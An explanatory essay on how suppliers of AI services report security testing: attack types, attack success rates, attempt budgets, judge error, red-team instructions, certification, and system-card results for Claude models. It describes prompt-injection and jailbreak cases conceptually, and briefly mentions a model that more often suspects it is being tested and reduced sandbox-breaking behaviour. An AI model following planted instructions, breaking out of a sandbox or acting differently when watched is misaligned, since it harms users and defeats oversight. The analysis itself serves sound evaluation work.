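# What suppliers of AI services disclose about security, robustness and attack testing

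## What is a security disclosure for an AI service, and who needs it?

An AI service is a function built on machine learning that a customer uses over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API), the agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. For example, the customer sends an audio recording and gets back a transcript. The supplier, the organisation that offers the service, does the processing on its own machines, where the customer cannot see it. A security disclosure is anything the supplier tells outsiders about attacks on the service, how well it resists them and how it is protected. It may be a contract clause, the supplier's answers to a buyer's questionnaire, or a system card, a document that developers of large models now use to report safety and security tests when they release a model.

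An AI service is rarely just one model. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, gives the example of a speech translation service that uses one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. A chatbot combines a language model with the supplier's standing instructions to that model, filters on inputs and outputs, and often connections to documents, a browser or a mailbox. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere.

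The distinction matters for security because both the protections and the weaknesses may sit outside the model. Suppose a language model occasionally follows a malicious instruction. In a chat window with no other connections, it will only produce a bad answer, but if it has access to a mailbox, it may let a stranger read the user's mail. A supplier can also add protections, such as a classifier that blocks suspicious requests, another that checks the answers, and a cap on the number of queries per account. A test of the model alone misses these connections and protections, so a customer who reads only its results may think the service more or less secure than it is. Testing each part separately is not enough either, because the classifiers are often language models themselves. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US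 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a classifier and the model it guards may fail together.

### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Attacks outside the laboratory tend to be cruder. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

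A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block, such as a request to play a character who has no rules.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input to divert it from its task. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions, as when a shopper tells a store's chatbot to ignore the store's rules and offer a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a web page, a file or a tool result. For example, an email assistant that summarises the inbox may follow an instruction in a message to forward the user's mail to an outside address. The victim in that case is usually the user, who only received the email.

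Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after less than 24 hours because Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter and users had taught it to misbehave. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour.

Two other attacks steal information instead of changing the model's behaviour. In model extraction, the attacker sends a service many queries and uses the answers to work out how the model is built or to train a copy. A competitor could do this to a paid credit-scoring service. The copy will not be exact, but it may perform about as well. In training data recovery, the attacker seeks information about the people or documents in the training data. If someone types the opening words of a text that a language model has memorised, the model may complete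 it with a real person's email address or phone number. Sometimes the attacker only needs to establish that a person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a medical study of patients with a rare disease, this would reveal that the person has the disease.

### What the attacker knows, and whether the attacker adapts

The difficulty of each of these attacks depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights.

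Restricting outsiders to black-box access gives a closed service only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and then use the successful inputs on the real target. Researchers used roughly this method to get past the security firm Proofpoint's email protection. A service that returns a confidence score with each answer gives an attacker more information than one that returns only a yes or no.

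Attackers also differ in persistence. A static attacker runs through a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences with attacks they designed for the purpose. Many of those defences had seemed to work against weaker attackers.

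Some cryptographic systems have a mathematical proof that they are secure under stated conditions. Widely used machine-learning methods have no equivalent, and the techniques that certify resistance to certain small changes in an input cover only a narrow set of attacks. For most services, the evidence of security is therefore a record of who tried to break the system, with what access and for how long, and a customer who sees only the conclusion has little basis for judging it.

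### The FactSheets proposal

The idea that an AI supplier should put this record in a standard document comes from *FactSheets*, which IBM researchers first posted in August 2018 and revised in 2019. They borrowed it from industries such as telecommunications and transport, where a supplier may issue a declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets a given standard. The declaration is often voluntary and the supplier runs the tests itself, whereas certification requires an outside body to run them. Under US consumer-product rules, many manufacturers may declare compliance themselves, but a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission must test children's products.

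Arnold and colleagues wanted AI services to start with the lighter, voluntary form. They argued that compulsory outside checks could stifle a young industry whose requirements were still unsettled, and they expected certification to follow later, if at all, for the uses with the highest stakes. However, a declaration of conformity presupposes a standard, and none existed for resistance to attack. They recognized this gap and that suppliers would have to describe their own test procedures until standard ones existed.

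In the security part of the questionnaire, the supplier has to explain how someone could attack or abuse the service, which applications it does not suit, how it protects user data and what the supplier will do if there is a breach. The supplier must also say whether it checked the service for robustness against adversarial attacks and, if so, describe the policies it checked, the types of attack, the methods and the results. This robustness item covers most of what a customer would want to know.

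But a supplier could also answer "proprietary", which the paper defines as something the supplier cannot disclose in public, usually for competitive reasons. The paper states this rule at the start of the opening questions about the service's purpose, though its sample answers also use it later. Arnold and colleagues expected a supplier who withheld something to offer a substitute. For example, a company that detects fraudulent health-insurance claims might keep its algorithm to itself, but it should still be able to name the class of algorithm and show sample outputs with explanations. They gave no such guidance for security answers, and the questionnaire has no separate reply for facts that would help an attacker.

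A sample completed sheet describes a fictitious fingerprint-verification service for makers of access-control systems. In its use case, a lock manufacturer is building a system with a fingerprint sensor and a keypad to sell to call centres. The system unlocks when the service reports a match. Under robustness, the supplier says it used techniques from a 2011 research paper to check for two kinds of attack, model inversion (reconstructing private data from a model's responses) and hill climbing (changing an input step by step towards a match), and reports that "Our service passed these tests."

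The lock manufacturer can take some things from this. It knows the names of two attacks and can look up the method. Here is what it still cannot find out:

- What passing means. The attacks may have failed every time, or they may have succeeded less often than some threshold that the supplier chose.
- How many tries the testers had against each fingerprint. An attack that fails in 50 attempts may work in 5,000.
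- What the testers could see. Hill climbing normally relies on a score that rises as the forged print gets closer, and this service returns only match or no match. If the testers had no score, the pass may show little more than that they had nothing to climb.
- Whether they adapted. Nothing in the answer suggests that anyone looked at this service's own defences and tried to defeat them.
- Which version they tested, and when. The supplier dates its current algorithm to 2010 and its cloud release to 2017, but gives no date for the attack tests.

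The two tests also don't cover every attack. When asked how someone could attack the service, the supplier replies that many attacks are possible and cites a review article. A lock manufacturer would worry about a fake finger held to the sensor at least as much as about model inversion, but the sheet has no result for fake fingers. Real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. The investigators found that the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of the optimisation methods in the research literature.

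The same sheet gives much more detail about accuracy than about attacks. For ordinary performance, the supplier names a public dataset and reports an equal error rate of 3.7%, which is the error rate when wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally frequent. A customer could rerun that test. For attacks, the supplier gives only a verdict and, under "other comments", an assurance that it takes security very seriously. Arnold and colleagues say that they would expect a real supplier to give much more detail. Their second invented supplier, which tracks trending topics on social media, gives an even weaker answer. Asked whether it tested for robustness, it says yes but describes only a filter for bad feedback data and no test.

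### Why buyers and sellers might both want disclosure

Arnold and colleagues argue that suppliers have an economic reason to fill in such a sheet voluntarily, because it could prevent a "market for lemons". The phrase comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets in which the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not. They give the argument only a sentence, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that half the services are well defended and worth 100 to a buyer, and the other half are poorly defended and worth 40. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 70. If a well-defended service costs 80 to provide, its supplier loses money on every sale and either leaves the market or stops paying for security. Only poorly defended services remain, and the price falls to 40. This leaves both the careful supplier and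 a buyer who would have paid 90 for a well-defended service worse off.

Disclosure lets a careful supplier show what it has. Arnold and colleagues expected this to become a competitive advantage, and they expected peer pressure to eventually make disclosure sheets a de facto requirement, much like energy labels on appliances. I think this holds only for disclosures that a careless supplier cannot easily copy, since any company can write that its service passed. Arnold and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy. They want standard metrics and test conditions because a supplier left to choose may pick those that make its service look good. They also propose that suppliers may add results to a sheet but never delete them. Both ideas apply at least as strongly to attack tests, because the choice of attacker can decide the result.

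### The readers and their decisions

The customer has to decide whether to use the service, for what, and with which precautions. Several people may share that decision. A developer wants to know whether the model can safely have access to a mailbox, a procurement officer compares suppliers, and a lawyer looks at who bears the loss. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that known limitations are perhaps the most actionable part of a system card, because an organisation can respond by adding its own guardrails or having a person approve certain actions. Many customers are also suppliers. The lock manufacturer, for example, has to inform its call centres and can tell them only what it knows itself.

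An auditor needs evidence beyond the supplier's claims to decide whether they are true. Arnold and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to establish which version of a service was running at any past moment, how it had changed and, where appropriate, what it would have answered. A regulator decides whether the service complies with the law and whether to step in, and may need to compare suppliers against their wishes. Researchers use the same information to choose what to test next and to learn whether a defence that worked for one supplier would work for others.

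Attackers also read public disclosures, and use them to decide whether a service is worth attacking and where to begin. Vassilev and colleagues include limiting public information among the measures that may make attacks harder, but note that such measures can interfere with legitimate use.

To decide whether its access-control system needs its own lockout, the lock manufacturer must know how many tries the testers had and whether the service slows down after repeated failures. A burglar planning the same attack would want the same two facts. The case for publishing or withholding each detail depends on how much more it would help him than what he could learn by sending queries, which is an empirical question.

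## What does a robustness figure measure, and what must be reported with it?

The fictitious fingerprint supplier reported only that its service had passed. Most developers of large language models now give a number, usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that reached their goal. But developers differ in what they count, how many tries they give the attacker and what they treat as a success. These choices can move the figure for the same model from under 5% to over 60%.

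### Attempts and scenarios

A test normally consists of scenarios, each giving the attacker a particular goal, such as getting an email assistant to forward a message to a stranger. The testers may try the same scenario many times with different wording. The success rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The rate per scenario can be interpreted only alongside the attempt budget, k, which is the number of attempts the attacker had in each scenario.

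The share of attack attempts that succeed can be far lower than the share of target behaviours that attackers can eventually produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to break their policies while working with tools. Just over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from some of the attacks, and most models produced nearly 100% of its target behaviours within ten queries. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark keeps only strong attacks, but much of it comes from counting behaviours instead of attempts.

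A reported success rate may be per attempt, not per scenario, even when the attacker had many attempts at each scenario. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and reported a success rate of 1.4% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This is a percentage of the attacks the model encountered, and each reported figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% corresponds to roughly 30 to 45 successful attacks. These could all have occurred in one badly defended environment or been spread over dozens, and the difference would matter a great deal to a customer.

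Some suppliers report how often a model resists attacks rather than how often it fails. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors to other software, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. The share of failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, although the drop in the score looks small.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If a supplier gives only the rate for a single attempt, it is tempting to compute the rest. Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

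$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 make it possible to test this. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the security firm Gray Swan attacked the model with prompt injections after one, ten and a hundred attempts. It used attacks from the competition's arena that had worked against several models. As The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported, the success rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. Here is how they compare with the formula:

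| Attempts (k) | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured | 63% of scenarios at p = 7.5%, the rest immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The formula is not far off at ten attempts, but at a hundred it predicts that fewer than 1% of scenarios will remain unbroken, and 37% did. The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The easy ones are broken early, and further attempts on the hard ones fail. The last column shows an invented benchmark in which 37% of the scenarios can never be broken and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success. It reproduces all three measurements almost exactly.

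This does not establish that 37% of the scenarios are immune, because a published curve is evidence only up to its last point. If each attempt on those scenarios had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, the attack success rate would still be about 63% at 100 attempts, but about 86% at 10,000.

If attempts are independent, the formula gives the highest success rate at k attempts that is possible with an average single-attempt rate of p. The lowest possible rate is p itself, which occurs if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the others. A single-attempt rate of 4.7% is therefore compatible with anything from 4.7% to 99% at 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from failures could in principle exceed the upper limit, though differences in difficulty between scenarios may lower the rate by more than learning raises it. In a coding test with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic reported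 success rates of 0.3% at one attempt and 10% at 200 for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The formula would have given 45% at 200 attempts.

Can a tester at least predict a large budget from a smaller one? Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to do it. They let the probability of success vary between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large k, the success rate is then approximately

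$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The fraction in front is a constant, so the parameter that matters most is α, which depends on how many requests have a very small chance of success. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 2.5. Using 100 attempts on each request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline method.

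That saving is more useful to a tester who has the results for each request than to a customer who has two averages. A Beta distribution that matches the first two Opus 4.5 figures gives about 85% at a hundred attempts, well above the 63% that Gray Swan measured. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters may change with the set of requests, the attacker, the model or the judge.

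Rankings can change with the number of attempts allowed, too. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, one method did better than another on the first attempt but worse by the fifteenth. Similarly, a service that is safer than another against a single attempt may be less safe against fifty.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this kind of mistake to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one, which no sample size could fix. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. They ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate on one attempt barely changed except at the highest temperatures,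 but the individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied. A supplier could therefore change the temperature without affecting its single-attempt figure, even though the change affects what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Suppliers therefore have to measure and publish how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts. A single-attempt figure may suit an attack that gets only one chance, such as a poisoned web page that an agent visits once. An attacker who controls thousands of pages, or can query the service for hours, gets many more attempts.

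### What zero successes show

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with the product's protections switched on, though the true success rate could still be above zero. In Anthropic's earlier browser test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards.

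If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 129 trials, it is about 2.3%. This is a 95% upper confidence bound, so the true rate may well be far lower. But if the true rate were 2%, 129 trials would still produce no successes about 7% of the time.

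The meaning of the 2.3% bound also depends on how many tries the attacker had in each of the 129 scenarios. With 100 tries in each, it is an upper limit on the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within 100 tries, which is fairly reassuring. With one try in each, it is an upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt, and by the formula above an attacker with 100 tries could then succeed up to 90% of the time. The Decoder also gives a rate of 3.7% without the protections. This cannot be a share of 129 scenarios, since four successful attacks would make 3.1% and five would make 3.9%, so the denominator must be something else, probably attempts.

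The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the service will face, but nobody can randomly sample future attacks. A new technique may succeed half the time against a service that has just withstood 129 older attacks.

The assumption that testers break most easily is that trials are independent. Suppose they write ten poisoned web pages, run the agent on each page 100 times and see no successful attacks. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.3%. But the runs on one page share the same text, layout and hidden instruction, so an agent that ignores the instruction once will probably ignore it again. If one in ten of all such pages would reliably fool the agent, the testers would have a 35% chance of picking ten harmless ones, and running each of them 100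 times would not reduce that chance. It is more cautious to count each page as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 26%.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. With m scenarios, r runs of each, and a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of trials is

$$\frac{mr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

Ten pages tested 100 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same page, give about as much information as 33 independent runs. If no attack succeeds, the test provides no estimate of this correlation, so it is safer to use the number of scenarios as the sample size than the number of runs.

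The computer-use test in the Opus 4.5 card shows why the number of scenarios should be reported. An adaptive attacker had up to 200 attempts per scenario, and the attack success rates for the different models and settings were 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%. Anthropic gives no number of scenarios beside these results, but all five are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had the 0% rate, and Anthropic wrote that it "fully saturated this benchmark". If there were 14 scenarios, the upper bound on its true attack success rate is about 19%. In the same table, the older Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking did worse with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), but with 14 scenarios that is a difference of one, which chance could explain.

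### Who decides that an attack worked, and compared with what?

People cannot read thousands of responses, so another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. This judge makes mistakes, and a low success rate is especially sensitive to them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that misses 10% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. If 5% of a system's responses are truly unsafe, a judge with these error rates will flag 33% of all responses, and most of those will be false alarms.

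If the error rates are known, the tester can work backwards. Let s be the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe responses it catches) and c its specificity (the share of safe responses it passes). The corrected rate is then

$$\frac{\text{flagged share}-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

In the example, that is (0.33 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 5%. The tester estimates s and c from a sample of human-labelled responses, and *How to Correctly Report* adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

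The largest recent public exercise shows how hard this is to do well. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight language models with openly available weights. The testers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime and privacy, and sent them to each model in plain form to get a baseline. They then rewrote the requests using known jailbreak techniques and sent them again, with one message per conversation and without adapting the attacks. They left one of the twelve attacks out of the results because the judge could not handle it, and MLCommons keeps the exact attacks private.

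An ensemble of language models scored each response from 0 to 2 on two scales: whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable, and whether it gave practical help. For most hazards, a response that scored 2 on either scale counted as unsafe. Several definitions are in use, and other studies count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to refuse, even if the answer is useless. Maple and colleagues give such differences as one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates.

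The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this 7.57-percentage-point difference the resilience gap. The 18.65% alone overstates the effect of the attacks, because it includes failures that plain requests also produce. Violent crimes and sexual content had similar unsafe shares under attack, 16.67% and 17.67%, but the share had risen from 1.56% for violent crimes and fallen from 20.31% for sexual content.

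Three of the eight systems also had negative gaps, so the attacks appeared to make them safer. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may misunderstand a disguised request and so give a harmless answer. It may have learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse any request written that way, even an innocent one. Or the judge may have failed to decode a disguised answer. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and only some of them would reassure a customer. Chance may also contribute. With 264 plain requests, a baseline near 11% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points either way, and the 1.56% for violent crimes is three responses out of 192.

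The judge is the bigger problem. When MLCommons compared it with human labels, it had passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of all responses, even if every one is safe, but in the benchmark it flagged 18.65%. Correcting the benchmark result for these rates gives a negative number of unsafe responses, so the rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. The labelled sample had 859 responses from only 15 starting requests and may have contained far more borderline cases than the benchmark. Nine reviewers agreed well on which responses were unsafe in a first batch of 40 (0.88), but a single person labelled the rest.

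*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this kind of mismatch and shows that an error in the judge's assumed accuracy affects the corrected rate in proportion to 1/(s + c − 1), which is about 2.2 for the MLCommons judge. With a weak judge, correction can leave the estimate further from the truth than the raw figure.

Maple and colleagues say that the absolute rates are imprecise, so they rely on comparisons between systems under the same judge. Such comparisons help if the judge errs equally often throughout. But they also report that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests, so some of the 7.57 points could come from the judge's errors. The benchmark is better evidence that testing with plain requests underestimates the risk for some hazards than it is for any particular percentage.

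### The instructions given to the attackers

Before red-teamers attack a system, they are told what to look for, but suppliers rarely treat these instructions as part of the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some defined harm by category, and others did not define it at all.

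The researchers then tested whether this matters. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model adapt each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them by the same method. Each attack was then run against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable responses. A single judge model scored these from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success.

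The level of detail in the instructions had a modest effect on average. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad harm, 16.1% when they narrowed it down, and 17.3% when they named a specific one. Some differences were larger. For physical harm, 13.9% of the attacks from broad instructions succeeded against GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, compared with about 5% of those from narrower instructions, because naming something like a particular poison tended to trigger refusals. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% for instructions that defined the harm and 18.7% for those that did not. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones.

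The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the total of 20,812 responses suggests. Feffer and colleagues did not vary these features themselves. Each of the five original texts either had examples or did not, so the sample for this question is closer to five than to 20,000, and some other property of the texts may explain the difference. They acknowledge this problem. The general pattern did recur when they used a stronger model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

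Their conclusion that a success rate without its instructions is "uninterpretable" seems too strong, since the average effects of instructions here are between two and seven points, while the attempt budget moved the Opus 4.5 figure by almost 60. But a shift from 14% to 22% is as large as many of the improvements that suppliers announce between versions. The choice of harm in the instructions also changed the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model (by a factor of about 1.24, against 1.31). If a report lists no failures in some area, the reader needs to know whether anyone asked the attackers to look there. If publishing the full instructions would help real attackers, a supplier can describe their length, scope, examples and definitions instead.

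### Classifiers, robust accuracy and certificates

For an image classifier, testers can define the attack more exactly by setting a perturbation limit, ε, on how much the attacker may change an input. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within that limit. A robust accuracy of 60% is meaningless unless the report also states ε and how the change was measured. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Another, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

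Testers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier and measuring the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. A stronger attack may cause more errors, so the result is an upper limit on the true value. A certificate proves that no change below a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. The share of inputs with a correct answer and a certified radius of at least ε is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

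The best-known method for large classifiers is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019. It has three steps. First, make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. Second, let the classifier label all the copies and take the most common label as the answer. Third, compute a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often that label wins. The answer then cannot change within an L2 radius of

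$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, which cannot overturn a large majority for one label.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, and the classifier calls 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph a stop sign. A cautious lower estimate of p is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If the classifier had called only 80% of the copies a stop sign, the radius would be about 0.21.

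A radius of 0.58 is small. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The black and white stickers that fooled road-sign classifiers change the image far more, so this certificate would not cover them. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 paper, the method certified correct classifications within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

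Certification was still confined to such narrow conditions in 2025. Vassilev and colleagues count randomized smoothing among the few defences for classifiers that have held up, alongside formal verification and training on adversarial examples, but each reduces accuracy or requires a great deal of computation. For language models, the main difficulty is stating the limit. An attacker can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning, so no small radius contains the attacks that matter. The language-model results from 2025 and 2026 discussed above all come from trying attacks rather than from certification.

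### The minimum facts

A customer can make sense of a robustness figure if the supplier states the following with it:

- The version and its settings. Without added safeguards, the computer-use rate for Opus 4.5 at 200 attempts was 28.6% with standard thinking and 0% with extended thinking.
- The date of the test. A figure can go out of date although the model stays the same, because attackers collect methods that work. Attacks from the 2025 competition also succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part.
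- The surface, and how the attack reaches it. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. (Both are above the 3.4% for all attempts together, so these averages must count or weight the attempts differently.)
- Which safeguards were on, and whether the customer gets them. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the rate per attempt in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on. The clean result for Opus 5 applies only with a protective mode in Anthropic's own products, so a company that builds its own browser agent on the model cannot assume it.
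- The type of attacker: a fixed list of attacks or an adaptive attacker, people or software, with what access and what instructions.
- The attempt budget, and whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario. Several points on the curve are much better than one.
- The sample size, with the number of different scenarios given separately from the number of runs.
- The judge, its definition of success, and its error rates on responses like those in the test. For jailbreaks, the baseline rate for plain requests belongs here too.
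- The uncertainty, as an interval that treats scenarios, and not repeated runs, as the independent units.

One of the results above would be reported roughly as follows. Anthropic reported in a November 2025 system card that Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 14.3% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts, with standard thinking and safeguards on. If that means 2 scenarios out of 14, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 43%. Anthropic does not say alongside the result who or what judged the attacks.

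## What do suppliers publish about attacks on their models?

A supplier usually publishes several documents about the same model, and some contain far more about attacks than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives scores on 14 capability benchmarks, most of them to a tenth of a percentage point. On security, it says that the model "includes robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology". It gives no attack success rate and refers readers to the system card for safety results. A customer who reads only this page is in much the same position as the lock manufacturer with the fingerprint service, with detailed information about performance but little more than an assurance about attacks.

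Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards as robust as before. The drop in blocks is no evidence of equal robustness, because a classifier may be raising fewer false alarms or letting more attacks through. Distinguishing between the two requires attack tests before and after the change. Three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found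 "some noticeable slippage" in the system card's safeguard and harmlessness measures, though he added that most of the rates were still very high.

System cards can be much more informative. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives most of the facts a customer needs to interpret a robustness figure and also shows how misleading some earlier figures were.

### Fable 5.1 and its attackers

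Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against indirect prompt injection in coding, tool use, web browsing and computer use, where the model clicks and types in ordinary programs. The coding and computer-use tests mainly used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and some human guidance. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it without adapting it to Fable 5.1.

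Anthropic ran each test with and without two extra protections. The first is a set of probes that flag anything in a tool's results that looks like a planted instruction. The second, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's dangerous actions.

| Surface and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without extra protections | With extra protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 (probes) |
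| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 (probes) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 (probes) |
| Browser, attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 (auto mode) |

The two coding rows show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the newer version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate per attempt was about six times as high against the same model in the same 40 scenarios.

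They also show why a customer needs both rates. Against the newer Shade, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only two more of the 40 scenarios. The rate per attempt matters more to a customer worried about mass attacks, in which a stranger sends one poisoned message to thousands of people, while the rate per scenario matters more if an attacker targets one company and can keep trying.

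Anthropic regards these tests as much harsher than real attacks, because attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Both points are reasonable, but weaker for a popular product with default settings, because attackers can buy the same product and practise on their own copy. Anthropic also writes in the card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Each recipient then sees a single attempt, so the attacker gets many tries with less risk that a recipient will notice a pattern.

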